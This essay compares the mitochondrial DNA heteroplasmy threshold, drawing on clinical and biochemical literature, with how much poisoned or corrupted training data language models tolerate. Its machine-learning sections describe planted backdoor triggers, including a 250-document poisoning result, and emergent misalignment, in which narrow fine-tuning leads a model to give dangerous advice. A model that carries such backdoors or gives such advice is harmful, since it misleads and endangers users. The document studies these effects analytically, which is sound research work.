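# The mitochondrial heteroplasmy threshold as a model for corrupted training data

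## Mitochondrial DNA, training data and the comparison between them

Mitochondria are compartments inside cells that convert the energy in food into a form the cell can use. They have their own small genome, mitochondrial DNA (mtDNA), with hundreds to thousands of copies per cell. Sometimes only some of those copies carry a harmful mutation, a state called heteroplasmy. A cell in that state often works normally until the level of mutant copies passes a threshold, after which its function falls steeply. Developers of machine-learning models face a similar problem. Some of the data a model learns from may be false, harmful or planted, and developers need to know how much of this data there can be before the model's behaviour changes.

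### Healthy and sick carriers of one mutation

The mutation m.8993T>G replaces the T at position 8993 of mtDNA with a G. It damages ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes ATP, the molecule cells use for energy. According to the clinical reference *Mitochondrial DNA-Associated Leigh Syndrome Spectrum* (Ball, Thorburn and Rahman, 2003, last updated 2024), people with the mutation in fewer than 60 per cent of their mtDNA copies usually have no symptoms, or only migraines and mild changes in the retina. Between 70 and 90 per cent, carriers may have NARP, a combination of nerve damage, poor coordination and failing sight. Above 90 per cent, they typically have Leigh syndrome, a degenerative brain disease that usually begins in the first year of life. Up to half of patients with Leigh syndrome and its close variants die by the age of three.

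A person can carry the mutation in half of their mtDNA copies and feel well, while a relative with somewhat more can be gravely ill. OMIM's *Leigh Syndrome, Mitochondrial; MILS*, an entry in a catalogue of human genetic disorders, describes one such family. The mother had 78 per cent mutant mtDNA, with retinal degeneration and migraines. Her four affected children all had more than 95 per cent.

The pattern is looser than it looks from these figures. Licchetta, Ferri and colleagues (2021), in *Epilepsy in MT‐ATP6 ‐ related mils/NARP*, examined 11 people with m.8993T>G. Four patients with a severe form between NARP and Leigh syndrome had 96 to 98 per cent mutant mtDNA, and two carriers without symptoms had 44 and 74 per cent, which fits the pattern. But another person in the group had eye disease at only 48 per cent. Naveed, Abu Al-Burak and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Retinal and Neurologic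 Findings in a Family*, described a mother and son in whom the pattern was nearly reversed. The mother, with 38.8 per cent in her blood, had widespread retinal damage, while her son, with 87 per cent, could still see normally. Age probably explains part of the difference, since the mother was 57 at the first examination and the son 17. The mutant percentage seems to sort groups of patients much better than it sorts individuals. Ball and colleagues themselves call the data broadly indicative rather than precise, because retrospective studies cannot fully avoid bias in which carriers are seen by doctors.

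### What mitochondria do, and why a cell has so many genomes

Mitochondria produce about 90 per cent of a cell's energy (Smith, Moreira and colleagues, 2024, *A systematic review on the biochemical threshold of mitochondrial genetic variants*). Most of it comes from oxidative phosphorylation, in which protein complexes in the mitochondrion's inner membrane pump protons across it and ATP synthase uses the resulting gradient to make ATP. A mitochondrion contains more than 1,100 different proteins, and nuclear DNA encodes nearly all of them. Mitochondrial DNA (mtDNA) encodes only 13, but all 13 are parts of the energy-making machinery, and its other genes encode RNA needed to build them. A fault in mtDNA therefore tends to cause an energy shortage, and organs that use a lot of energy, such as the brain, are among the most likely to suffer.

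The nucleus holds two copies of a typical gene, but a cell has far more copies of mtDNA because it contains many mitochondria, each with five to ten copies. Smith and colleagues put the total at roughly 1,000 to 10,000 per cell, though it depends heavily on the type of cell. *Precision mitochondrial medicine* (Chinnery, Hirose and Enriquez, 2022) gives about 100 for a sperm cell and many tens of thousands for a skeletal muscle fibre. Cells copy and break down mtDNA continuously, independently of the nuclear DNA, and chance affects which copies end up in which cell, which is how one mother can have both healthy and severely ill children.

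The mutant share, written *h*, is the fraction of a cell's mtDNA copies that carry the mutation. With *m* mutant copies and *w* normal ("wild-type") ones,

*h* = *m* / (*m* + *w*),

so a cell with 1,200 mutant and 800 normal copies has a mutant share of 0.6, or 60 per cent. Doctors usually report one figure for a blood or tissue sample, and this is an average over a great many cells. A sample at 50 per cent might consist of cells that are all at 50 per cent, or of cells half of which have no mutant copies and half of which have nothing else.

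*Origins of tissue and cell-type specificity in mitochondrial DNA (mtDNA) disease* (Burr and Chinnery, 2024) distinguishes the biochemical threshold, at which an individual cell begins to malfunction, from the clinical threshold, at which a tissue or organ has enough malfunctioning cells to cause symptoms. In muscle samples from patients, a stain for one of the energy-making enzymes shows a patchwork of working and failing fibres. The failing fibres are those whose share of mutant mtDNA is above the biochemical threshold. The weakness of the muscle depends on how many fibres are failing, so the muscle can decline gradually even though each fibre changes sharply.

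### How models learn, and how training data goes bad

A language model is a mathematical function that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. It has millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In pretraining, developers start from random parameters and adjust them until the model predicts well across a very large body of text, much of it from the public web. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with up to 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter.

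Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. Developers use it to turn a pretrained model into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses dangerous requests.

In both stages, the training program works through the data in small groups of examples called mini-batches. It measures the model's error on one mini-batch, adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce that error, and moves on to the next. Each adjustment is one training step. Souly and colleagues used 32 examples per step in their fine-tuning experiments.

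Data poisoning is the deliberate insertion of corrupted examples into training data. The AI company Anthropic notes that pretraining text includes personal websites and blog posts, so anyone can publish material that may end up in a model's training set. Corruption can also be accidental, as when a web page is wrong, and "corrupted example" here covers both cases.

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. One of the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted made the model produce gibberish after a certain phrase and write normally otherwise. Ordinary tests can miss a backdoor because they are unlikely to contain the trigger.

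Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrowly bad examples. For instance, a model fine-tuned on code with hidden security flaws may give dangerous advice on subjects unrelated to code, even without any trigger.

### The mapping

| In the cell | In machine learning |
|---|---|
| Mutant mtDNA copy | Corrupted example |
| Normal mtDNA copy | Clean example |
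| Cell | Trained model |
| Loss of energy supply | Harmful behaviour |

The counterpart of a trained model is a single cell, and not a patient, so the biochemical threshold is the one to compare with.

There appears to be no published work that compares heteroplasmy with training data. The table combines two separate literatures, and any prediction from it is an inference that no one in either field has set out to test. *The prion theory of artificial intelligence*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, is the closest work. Its model is the prion, a misfolded protein that causes disease without any genetic material. The essay argues against what it calls a viral theory of AI risk, in which some identifiable piece of the system encodes the bad behaviour and the task is to keep such pieces out. The heteroplasmy comparison is closer to the viral theory, because it also assumes that the bad pieces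 can be identified, but it is used to predict how many of them a system can tolerate.

An obvious difficulty with the comparison is that mitochondrial thresholds are high. *Diagnostic and therapeutic innovations in myocardial infarction*, a recent medical review, gives the general range as 60 to 90 per cent mutant mtDNA. Hsieh, Kautz and colleagues (2026), in *Single-cell multi-omic analysis of mitochondrial mutational mosaicism and dynamics*, give the traditional figure as 60 to 80 per cent, but point to newer genetic evidence of effects at lower levels. Mancio-Cárdenas, García-Ortiz and colleagues (2026), in *Mitochondrial Genomic Variation in Rare and Metabolic Diseases*, deny that any one number holds across mutations, tissues and diseases. Even with these qualifications, the typical threshold is nowhere near a fraction of one per cent. Souly and colleagues, by contrast, planted a working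 backdoor in their largest model with 250 documents. These made up 0.00016 per cent of its training tokens, and a threshold of 60 per cent is 375,000 times higher.

The biology alone therefore does not predict that a small fraction of bad data does harm. It would predict that a model trained on data that was one-third corrupt would behave normally. The last row of the table suggests why this prediction fails. *Mitochondrial DNA mutations in ageing and cancer*, another review, describes most mtDNA mutations as functionally recessive, meaning that normal copies can make up for what the mutant ones fail to do. The harm in a cell comes from a missing function, whereas a model learns an extra behaviour from a corrupted example. Clean examples do not obviously cancel that behaviour, especially when it depends on a trigger that no clean example contains.

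The shape of the dose-response curve, which plots the effect against the amount of bad material, might still carry over. In the mitochondrial model, this curve is nearly flat at first and then steep. Only experiments on language models can show where the steep part lies for them. Even for cells, the evidence on the curve's shape is weaker than its textbook status suggests. Smith and colleagues collected 76 publications that measured both the mutant share and the activity of the energy-making complexes, and concluded that few studies had covered a wide enough range of mutant shares to locate a threshold.

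### Corrupted share, corrupted count and training time

Part of the gap between 60 per cent and 0.00016 per cent may arise because the corrupted share is the wrong measure. The share is the number of corrupted examples divided by the size of the whole data set, *s* = *k* / *N* (researchers often count tokens instead of examples). The corrupted count is *k* alone. The same 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.0035 per cent for a model with 600 million parameters, which trained on much less text. The backdoor worked in both models, even though the share differed more than twentyfold. Any threshold expressed as a share would therefore seem to fall as models grew, while one expressed as a count would stay roughly constant.

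Whether an experiment can separate the effect of the share of poisoned examples from the effect of their count depends on its design. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), a study of poisoned fine-tuning data, includes one comparison that can and one that cannot. The first adds clean examples to a fixed set of 5,000 poisoned ones, so the share falls while the count stays constant. The second varies the poisoned fraction of a 30,000-example training set, so the share and the count rise together, and either could cause a jump in the results.

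Biologists face the same ambiguity. Chinnery and colleagues note that, for some mutations, the absolute amount of normal mtDNA appears to determine whether a cell malfunctions. If two cells each have a mutant share of 80 per cent, but one has 1,000 copies of mtDNA and the other has 5,000, the first has 200 normal copies and the second has 1,000. With such a mutation, the cells could fare quite differently even though *h* is identical.

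Training time is another separate quantity. If the data is well shuffled, a share *s* of it is corrupted and each mini-batch holds *B* examples, then after *t* steps the model has been trained on about *s* × *t* × *B* corrupted examples. This number keeps growing even though the share stays constant. Suppose, for illustration, that a bad behaviour appears abruptly once a model has been trained on 200 corrupted examples, and that *B* is 32. With a corrupted share of 1 per cent the behaviour appears at about step 625, and with 2 per cent at about step 313. A researcher who tests both models at step 400 will find the behaviour only in the 2 per cent model, and may report a threshold between 1 and 2 per cent. By step 1,000 both models have it, so the same test would no longer show a threshold in that range.

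Real measurements also depend on when they are taken, even where there is no jump. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) compares language models pretrained with various fractions of their tokens corrupted with a clean model at the same point in training. The loss of quality followed an approximate power law, growing roughly in proportion to the corrupted share raised to a fixed power, so the curve was smooth and had no jump. But its slope and height drifted during training, so a figure for the harm done by a given share means little without the training time.

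Conversely, a sudden change can occur over time while the mutant share stays almost constant. Ball and colleagues point out that in carriers of m.8993T>G, the proportion of mutant mtDNA varies very little with age. Yet children with Leigh syndrome typically lose skills suddenly, some months after birth and often just after a viral infection. For the same reason, an abrupt turn to bad behaviour in the middle of a model's training does not prove that there is a threshold in the corrupted share.

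## How healthy copies hide a defect until spare capacity runs out

A cell can tolerate a high share of mutant mtDNA because it usually has more working energy-producing machinery than it needs. Its normal mtDNA copies keep making that machinery, and losing some of it has little effect while the remainder meets the cell's needs. Once the remainder falls short, each further loss reduces the cell's energy supply. A simple formula can express this idea, and researchers have tested part of it by poisoning mitochondria with small, increasing doses of cyanide.

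### From mutant DNA to symptoms

A mutation in one of the 13 protein genes of mtDNA damages one protein, while a mutation in the gene for a transfer RNA, which delivers one kind of amino acid, can slow the production of nearly all 13. These proteins combine with others encoded in the nuclear genome to form ATP synthase and three of the four complexes of the respiratory chain, which passes electrons from food to oxygen. A mitochondrion with too few working complexes uses less oxygen and makes less ATP, and symptoms appear once enough cells run short of ATP.

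A loss at one step can cause a smaller loss at the next. In their 2003 review *Mitochondrial threshold effects*, Rossignol, Faustin and colleagues distinguished three threshold effects. The phenotypic threshold effect is the overall pattern, in which a defect shows only once the mutant share passes some level. In the translational threshold effect, protein production can stay close to normal although many mtDNA copies carry a mutation. In the biochemical threshold effect, which comes later, a complex can lose much of its activity before the mitochondrion consumes less oxygen or makes less ATP. Burr and Chinnery use "biochemical threshold" more broadly, for the mutant share at which a cell malfunctions, whichever step is responsible.

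The activity of a complex can fall much less than the share of healthy mtDNA copies. *Analysis of the Potential for N4-Hydroxycytidine To Inhibit Mitochondrial Replication and Function*, a study of a drug compound, cites cells in which 85 per cent of mtDNA copies had a premature stop signal in the gene for COX1, a core part of the enzyme cytochrome c oxidase. Only 15 per cent of the copies could produce the full protein, yet the enzyme's activity was 70 per cent of normal. *Development and characterization of cell models harbouring mtDNA deletions* describes a smaller effect in cybrids, which are cultured cells given a donor's mitochondria. The donors had Pearson syndrome, in which a stretch of the mtDNA is missing. When 60 per cent or more of the copies had the deletion, the cells had less cytochrome c oxidase, but its activity fell less than its quantity, apparently because each remaining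 molecule did more work.

One defect can also use up the reserve that would have hidden another. Mice without the gene *Slirp* are essentially healthy, and so are mice with a certain mutation in a mitochondrial transfer RNA gene. *LRPPRC and SLIRP synergize to maintain sufficient and orderly mammalian mitochondrial translation* reports that embryos with both defects made less protein than normal development requires and developed only until about day 13.

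### Complementation

A recessive mutation in a nuclear gene has no visible effect in someone who also has a normal copy, usually because one copy makes enough of the product. Most mtDNA mutations are recessive in a similar way, but a cell may have hundreds of normal copies. These copies supply the RNA or protein that the mutant copies fail to make, a process called complementation.

Complementation works only if the products of normal copies reach the places where mutant copies fail to supply them. This is possible because mitochondria often fuse and mix their contents. If mitochondria were sealed off from one another, those with only mutant copies would fail one by one as the mutant share rose, and the cell would decline more gradually.

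This masking also depends on the mutant copies being merely useless, because normal copies cannot fully make up for a defective product that interferes with the working ones. Mourier, Ruzzenente and colleagues (2014), in *Loss of LRPPRC causes ATP synthase deficiency*, found something similar in mice lacking LRPPRC, a nuclear gene that mitochondria need. Their heart mitochondria accumulated half-built, inactive pieces of ATP synthase. These raised the voltage across the inner membrane and increased the production of reactive oxygen species, which can damage the cell. Such pieces are a closer match for a harmful behaviour that a model has learned, while training examples of pure noise may be closer to the recessive case, in which the mutant copies are merely useless.

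### The simplest threshold

Suppose that a cell with no mutant copies could do *s* times as much of some task as it needs to. If normal copies contribute equally and mutant copies contribute nothing, a cell with mutant share *h* has a capacity of *s*(1 − *h*) times its need. It functions normally as long as this is at least 1, so the threshold is the point where *s*(1 − *h*) = 1, or

*h* = 1 − 1/*s*.

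With *s* = 2.5, function holds until 60 per cent of the copies are mutant, and with *s* = 10 until 90 per cent. *Metabolic control analysis and mitochondrial pathologies* (Letellier, 1998) likewise notes that where the threshold is around 90 per cent, 10 per cent of normal DNA is enough to maintain function. Past the threshold, function equals *s*(1 − *h*) and falls in a straight line to zero. A cell with *s* = 10 loses half its function as the mutant share rises from 90 to 95 per cent.

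The formula is an illustration, and real cells break its assumptions. As the COX1 example shows, activity need not fall in proportion to the number of normal copies. The cell's energy need can also change. *Mitochondrial DNA density homeostasis accounts for a threshold effect* models cybrids with a common disease mutation and proposes that cells shrink as the mutant share rises. Shrinking keeps normal mtDNA at the same density and reduces the cell's energy need, so on this account *s* is not constant. The threshold comes when the cell reaches its minimum size.

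### A smooth curve from metabolic control analysis

Several steps usually limit a process together in practice, but the simple formula also treats a complex as either irrelevant or fully limiting. Metabolic control analysis, which biochemists developed in the 1970s, measures how much each step limits the overall rate. The flux control coefficient *C* is the fractional change in the rate of the whole process divided by the small fractional change in one step's activity that caused it. If removing 1 per cent of an enzyme slows respiration by 0.1 per cent, then *C* = 0.1. In a simple chain the coefficients add up to 1, so when there are many steps, most of them must have little control.

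A rough model of the chain treats each step as a resistance to the flow of electrons. Set the total resistance to 1 and let one step account for a part *C* of it. When the activity of that step falls to a fraction *E* of normal, its resistance rises to *C*/*E*, while the other steps still contribute 1 − *C*. The flux *J*, meaning the rate of the whole process relative to normal, is 1 divided by the new total:

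*J* = *E* / (*C* + (1 − *C*)*E*).

If activity falls in proportion to the mutant share, *E* = 1 − *h*. The table compares this curve with the simpler model.

| Mutant share *h* | Simple model, *s* = 2.5 | Simple model, *s* = 10 | Smooth model, *C* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 60% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| 95% | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.34 |

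The smooth curve steepens throughout, with no jump or corner. With *C* = 0.1, it is a hundred times steeper at the end than at the start. Someone who measured only a few points could easily mistake it for a sharp threshold.

The threshold on such a curve depends on how much loss of function we choose to count. With *C* = 0.1, the cell has lost 10 per cent of its function at a mutant share of 53 per cent, 20 per cent at 71 per cent and half at 91 per cent. Researchers could report any of these shares as "the threshold". Similarly, the threshold on a model's dose-response curve depends on what rate of bad answers a researcher counts as a change in behaviour.

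This formula is also just one possible illustration. *Context-Dependent Role of Mitochondrial Fusion-Fission in Clonal Expansion of mtDNA Mutations*, for instance, uses an S-shaped curve with its midpoint at 75 per cent mutant copies and a separate parameter for its steepness. That curve can fit data well, but the modeller has to supply its midpoint, whereas in the other two formulas the threshold follows from the cell's reserve, which researchers can measure independently.

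### Poisoning one enzyme

Cytochrome c oxidase, the last complex in the respiratory chain, passes electrons to oxygen. Cyanide blocks it, so a researcher can add cyanide in small steps to imitate a defect that removes more and more of this one enzyme. Letellier, Heinrich and colleagues did this in *The kinetic basis of threshold effects observed in mitochondrial diseases* (1994) and found that respiration had a threshold similar to the one in mitochondrial disease. They interpreted the result through metabolic control theory and built a mathematical model that simulated it. *Analysis of the Potential for N4-Hydroxycytidine* reports that cyanide can block 70 to 80 per cent of the oxidase in mitochondria from rat muscle and brain without any major change in respiration or ATP production.

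In these experiments, called inhibitor titrations, researchers measure the oxygen consumption of the whole chain and of the oxidase alone at each dose. To isolate the oxidase, they block the earlier part of the chain and feed electrons directly to the enzyme. A threshold plot shows whole-chain respiration against the percentage of the oxidase blocked. The curve is nearly flat at first and then falls in a roughly straight line. In the simple model this line is *s*(1 − *h*), with the blocked fraction in place of *h*, so extending it back to zero inhibition gives an estimate of *s*.

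In a later threshold plot by Mourier and colleagues, mitochondria from normal mouse hearts respired almost normally until less than 10 per cent of the oxidase activity remained, which corresponds to an *s* of about 10. The smooth formula fits this result poorly, because it would need a *C* of about 0.01 to keep respiration at 90 per cent of normal at that point. The team checked the result in mice without the gene *Surf1*, whose hearts have about 40 per cent less oxidase activity, and found normal respiration.

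Mourier and colleagues also used the plot to trace the failing energy supply in the mice with half-built ATP synthase to that defect. At 12 weeks, these animals' hearts had only about 10 per cent of the normal oxidase activity, which looked like an obvious cause, but normal mitochondria could nearly manage with that amount.

*Remodeling pathway control of mitochondrial respiratory capacity by temperature in mouse heart* (Lemieux, Blier and Gnaiger, 2017) gives a much lower threshold for the same organ. The study used azide, another inhibitor of the oxidase, on mouse heart fibres. At body temperature, the oxidase's capacity was only 1.72 times what the rest of the chain required, which puts the threshold at about 42 per cent.

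The fuel probably explains part of the difference. Lemieux and colleagues supplied electrons by two routes at once, as they argue happens in a living heart, while Mourier and colleagues mostly used one. In the fibres, a single route carried only 53 to 61 per cent of the combined flow. If the oxidase's capacity stays the same, using one route raises *s* to about 3 and the threshold to between 65 and 69 per cent. That is still well short of 90 per cent, so the fuel cannot explain the whole difference.

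Spare capacity looks even smaller in intact cells. In *Low Reserve of Cytochrome c Oxidase Capacity in Vivo* (1998), Villani, Greco and colleagues titrated several types of human cell with cyanide and found only 16 to 40 per cent more oxidase capacity than respiration used. From these reserves they calculated thresholds of 14 to 28 per cent, which match 1 − 1/*s*. They suggest that isolated mitochondria may lose essential molecules and their normal contacts with the rest of the cell, in which case older measurements would have overstated the reserve.

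However, Villani and colleagues had added an uncoupler to the intact cells. This chemical lets protons leak back across the inner membrane, so no gradient builds up to slow the respiratory chain. Piccoli, Scrima and colleagues (2006), in *Control by cytochrome c oxidase of the cellular oxidative phosphorylation system*, left out the uncoupler. In HepG2 liver cancer cells, they found a threshold of about 40 per cent, compared with the earlier 14 per cent, and a *C* of 0.6 to 0.7. They then blocked ATP synthase, a treatment that imitates a cell needing little new ATP. *C* fell to about 0.25 and the threshold rose to about 75 per cent.

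Piccoli and colleagues suggest that the complexes assemble differently under the two conditions. The simple formula gives nearly the same threshold without assuming any difference in assembly. A threshold of 40 per cent implies an *s* of 1.67. Blocking ATP synthase cut respiration by a factor of 3.3 but the capacity of the oxidase by a factor of only 1.3, so *s* should rise to about 4.2 and the threshold to 76 per cent. The agreement may be partly luck, but it supports the idea that the threshold depends on how hard the cell is working.

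A reserve can also be nearly gone while function still looks normal. Kuznetsov, Clark and colleagues (1994), in *Change in flux control coefficient of cytochrome c oxidase*, studied mice with a severe copper deficiency that had only about half the usual oxidase activity in their muscles. Their skeletal muscle fibres respired at the same maximal rate as those of healthy mice. But when the researchers inhibited the oxidase with azide, they found that its control coefficient was 0.87 in the deficient mice and 0.30 in healthy ones, so a small further loss of oxidase activity would have slowed the deficient mice's respiration almost in proportion.

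Starting from *C* = 0.30, the smooth formula predicts that losing this much oxidase would cut respiration by about 20 per cent and raise *C* to only 0.44. The actual bend was sharper. But the simple model is not right either, since it predicts that *C* is zero in healthy muscle. The comparison is suggestive at best, because it rests on five deficient and five healthy mice.

The titrations alone do not explain why patients' cells often tolerate mutant shares of 60 per cent or more. The largest reserve that Villani and colleagues found would hide a loss of only 28 per cent of the oxidase. If activity fell in proportion to the mutant share, such cells would show a defect long before 60 per cent. Compensation at an earlier step, when cells make the proteins, could explain the difference. The cells with 85 per cent mutant copies kept 70 per cent of their COX1 activity, and a cell with an *s* of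 1.4 needs 71 per cent. That would put the threshold at a mutant share of about 85 per cent, although the two figures come from separate experiments. A high threshold may therefore depend as much on how cells make proteins as on spare enzyme.

Cyanide is an imperfect stand-in for a mutation in other ways too. It acts on one complex within minutes, while a mutation gives cells years to adapt and may weaken several complexes at once. *In vivo control of respiration by cytochrome c oxidase* (Villani and Attardi, 1997) compared normal cells with cells that had a transfer RNA mutation, which greatly reduced both protein production and respiration. The mutant cells had more oxidase capacity relative to their remaining respiration, and a larger share of the oxidase had to be inhibited before respiration fell further. Their reserve was larger because another part of the chain had become the bottleneck,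 so a large reserve in one complex does not show that a cell is safe.

*Metabolic control analysis of respiration in human cancer tissue* warns that estimates of *C* can be unreliable when a pathway branches or when enzymes pass molecules directly to one another. The respiratory chain branches, and some of its complexes join into larger assemblies.

### Why some tissues fail first

Even when a mutation is present in every tissue, only some tissues become diseased. One reason is that the mutant share can differ between tissues. Rossignol, Malgat and colleagues (1999) argue in *Threshold effect and tissue specificity* that this cannot be the only reason. Another is that tissues differ in spare capacity. At a mutant share of 80 per cent, the simple model leaves a tissue with *s* = 10 at full function and a tissue with *s* = 2.5 at half.

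Mazat (1997), in *Metabolic control analysis and threshold effect in oxidative phosphorylation*, found that the threshold for a step correlates with its control coefficient, and therefore studied the coefficients in liver, kidney, brain, skeletal muscle and heart. Mazat also proposed a "double threshold" that accounts for how much energy a tissue needs. Suppose a muscle has *s* = 5 at rest and 70 per cent mutant copies, so its capacity is 1.5 times its need. If exercise doubles the need, capacity is only 0.75 times the new need, and a person who feels well at rest becomes weak when climbing stairs. Extra demand may also partly explain why children with Leigh syndrome often lose skills just after an infection.

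Some tissues may be able to activate extra capacity. *Mobilization of Adenine Nucleotide Translocators as Molecular Bases of the Biochemical Threshold* describes a reserve of idle carriers, proteins that move ATP out of mitochondria and ADP in. These carriers become active when the flow has to increase or when a mutation causes a defect, more readily in some tissues than in others.

Spare capacity may also differ between species. In humans, mutations in *SURF1* are a common cause of Leigh syndrome with cytochrome c oxidase deficiency. Mice without the gene appear healthy and, Mourier and colleagues note, may even live longer than normal mice.

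## Measured thresholds in cells and patients

The threshold is usually between 60 and 90 per cent, but it varies by mutation. *Mitochondrial DNA mutations in ageing and cancer* gives a threshold of about 60 per cent for large deletions, which remove a long stretch of mtDNA, and 80 to 90 per cent for m.3243A>G and m.8344A>G, two common mutations in transfer RNA genes. At least one mutation does damage below 10 per cent, and some people stay healthy with a harmful mutation in every copy of their mtDNA. The threshold also depends on the tissue and on what researchers measure.

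### Deletions and point mutations

A large deletion usually removes several genes at once, so the shortened copy contributes little. A copy with a single changed letter may still do part of its job, and the simple model of spare capacity can allow for this. If each mutant copy contributes a fraction *r* of what a normal copy does, the cell's capacity is *s*(1 − *h* + *rh*) times its need, and the threshold becomes

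*h* = (1 − 1/*s*) / (1 − *r*).

With *s* = 2.5, the threshold is 60 per cent if the mutant copies do not work at all (*r* = 0) and 86 per cent if they work at 30 per cent of the normal rate.

For m.3243A>G, *r* is probably lower than that. *Quantitative Variation in m.3243A > G Mutation Produce Discrete Changes in Energy Metabolism* (McMillan, Stewart and colleagues, 2019) reports that cybrids in which practically every copy was mutant respired 58 per cent less than normal cells at a normal blood-sugar level. In the model this means *sr* = 0.42, so *r* is about 0.17 and the threshold about 72 per cent. Partial function would then explain only about half of the gap in threshold between this mutation and the deletions.

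The threshold also depends on what is measured. *Mitochondrial DNA density homeostasis accounts for a threshold effect* (Aryaman, Johnston and Jones, 2017) cites two older experiments on m.3243A>G. In one, respiratory enzyme activity stayed normal up to a mutant share of about 60 per cent. In the other, oxygen consumption stayed normal up to about 90 per cent. Both results can be right, because spare enzyme can keep oxygen consumption normal after enzyme activity starts to fall.

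Mutations in the protein-coding genes fit the pattern less well. Smith and colleagues, whose review excluded transfer RNA mutations and large deletions, list cybrids with m.6930G>A, which puts a premature stop signal in the COX1 gene. Oxidase activity was 50 per cent of normal at a mutant share of 35 per cent, and 25 per cent of normal at 65 per cent. Both activity levels were lower than the share of normal copies, so the enzyme had no silent range. Muscle from a patient with a different premature stop in this gene, m.6708G>A, had 21 per cent of normal activity at a mutant share of 81 to 89 per cent, only slightly more than the 11 to 19 per cent of copies that were normal.

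Kidere, Zayakin and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of the m.13513G>A Variant on the Functions of the OXPHOS System*, studied a mutation that affects complex I, the first enzyme of the respiratory chain, and found that the enzyme's activity fell more steeply as the share of mutant copies rose. Cybrids with 50 per cent mutant copies lost 38 per cent of complex I activity, and cybrids with 70 per cent lost 77 per cent, so the last 20 points reduced activity about as much as the first 50. Respiration through complex I fell by 40 and 86 per cent, slightly more than the activity itself, so these cells had no visible reserve of the enzyme. With only two mutant cell lines, the experiment could not have detected a range below 50 per cent in which activity stays level.

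Patients' muscles vary even more. In Smith and colleagues' review, one patient with m.9789T>C had 10 per cent of normal oxidase activity at a mutant share of 50 per cent, while another with m.9396G>A had 78 per cent of normal activity at a mutant share of 94 per cent. Doctors mostly take muscle samples from people who are ill, so the published cases probably include too many in which a moderate mutant share did harm.

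### Tissues, single fibres and whole muscles

Smith and colleagues studied m.8993T>G, the mutation behind NARP and many cases of Leigh syndrome. In 13 muscle samples, ATP synthase activity fell as the mutant share rose (a rank correlation of −0.58), but they found no such relationship in nine samples of fibroblasts (connective-tissue cells). Six muscle samples with at least 95 per cent mutant copies had 27 to 63 per cent of normal activity. One person's platelets had only 77 per cent of normal activity at a mutant share of 10 per cent. Smith and colleagues take this as a hint that the threshold can lie far below 60 per cent, but the evidence is weak because it comes from one person and platelets may not reflect the brain.

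Some mutations are so mild that cells may never reach the threshold, even when all their mtDNA is mutated. In Leber hereditary optic neuropathy, a disease that destroys central vision, patients usually carry the mutation in all their mtDNA. According to Chinnery and colleagues, only about 40 per cent of male carriers and 10 per cent of female carriers develop symptoms. One mutation that causes the disease, m.3460G>A, roughly halves complex I activity in both fibroblasts and cybrids. But according to Smith and colleagues' review, the fibroblasts made ATP at a normal rate, while the cybrids made 60 per cent less. Both had the same mutation in the same share of their mtDNA, so the difference must come from the cells.

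Muscle biopsies let researchers compare the cellular threshold with the clinical one. As Burr and Chinnery explain, pathologists stain a slice of muscle for cytochrome c oxidase and succinate dehydrogenase. Only nuclear genes encode succinate dehydrogenase, so it still works in a fibre whose mtDNA is failing. A fibre that stains for succinate dehydrogenase but not for cytochrome c oxidase has passed the biochemical threshold. Researchers can then measure the mutant share in individual fibres. *Proximal Myopathy due to m.5835G>A Mutation in Mitochondrial MT-TY Gene* describes an earlier patient whose failing fibres had a mutant share of 98 per cent. This figure alone does not locate the threshold, because healthy fibres might tolerate 60 per cent or 95 per cent.

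Such fibres can together produce a gradual weakness in the muscle. If each fibre fails above a mutant share of 80 per cent, and the shares are spread evenly within 15 points of the muscle's average, then no fibres fail at an average of 65 per cent, a sixth fail at 70 per cent and half fail at 80 per cent. Averaging results across several training runs could make a sharp change look gradual in the same way.

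The average also depends on which tissue doctors test. *Inherited pathogenic mitochondrial DNA mutations and gastrointestinal stem cell populations* examined the digestive tracts of patients with m.3243A>G. The smooth muscle had very little oxidase activity, but fewer than 3 per cent of the cells in the lining were oxidase-deficient. The study's hypothesis was that the lining, whose cells divide constantly, had lost the mutation. The share of m.3243A>G in blood also falls with age, so a blood test on an older patient can badly understate the share in muscle.

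### One mutation from 0 to 100 per cent

*Progressive increase in mtDNA 3243A>G heteroplasmy causes abrupt transcriptional reprogramming* (Picard, Zhang and colleagues, 2014) is the best-known attempt to cover the whole range of heteroplasmy for one mutation. According to Wallace's public record of the data, *E GEOD 56158*, the team moved normal and mutant mtDNA from one patient's cell line into bone-cancer cells that had no mtDNA. They then depleted the mtDNA, let it multiply again and cloned the cells, which gave stable cybrids with about 0, 20, 30, 50, 60, 90 and 100 per cent mutant copies.

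Picard and colleagues sequenced the cells' RNA to measure gene activity. Small increases in the mutant share only modestly reduced the cells' capacity to use oxygen, but gene activity changed abruptly. Relative to cells at 0 per cent, the others fell into three groups, which the team compared with patients' diseases.

| Mutant share in cybrids | State of the cybrids | Patients with a similar share |
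|---|---|---|
| 20–30% | Less RNA from mtDNA, rounded mitochondria, small cells | Diabetes, occasionally autism (about 10–30%) |
| 50–90% | More RNA from mtDNA, elongated mitochondria, active genes for glycolysis | Disease of the brain and muscles (about 50–90%) |
| 100% | Less RNA from mtDNA, rounded mitochondria | Death around the time of birth (about 90–100%) |

Glycolysis breaks down glucose without oxygen and gives a cell some ATP when its mitochondria cannot. Picard and colleagues proposed that the nucleus can adopt only a few states in response to signals from the mitochondria, so a gradual change in those signals produces sudden jumps between states.

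The ranges for patients are rough. *Regulation of nuclear epigenome by mitochondrial DNA heteroplasmy* (2019) gives 20 to 30 per cent for diabetes or autism and 50 to 80 per cent for muscle disease. McMillan and colleagues give less than 45 per cent for the inherited diabetes and more than 85 per cent for MELAS, a syndrome of brain and muscle disease with stroke-like episodes. They also mention people who developed diabetes with only 0.01 to 0.1 per cent mutant copies. But diabetes is common, so some carriers would have it anyway, and carriers' blood may contain less of the mutation than their pancreas does.

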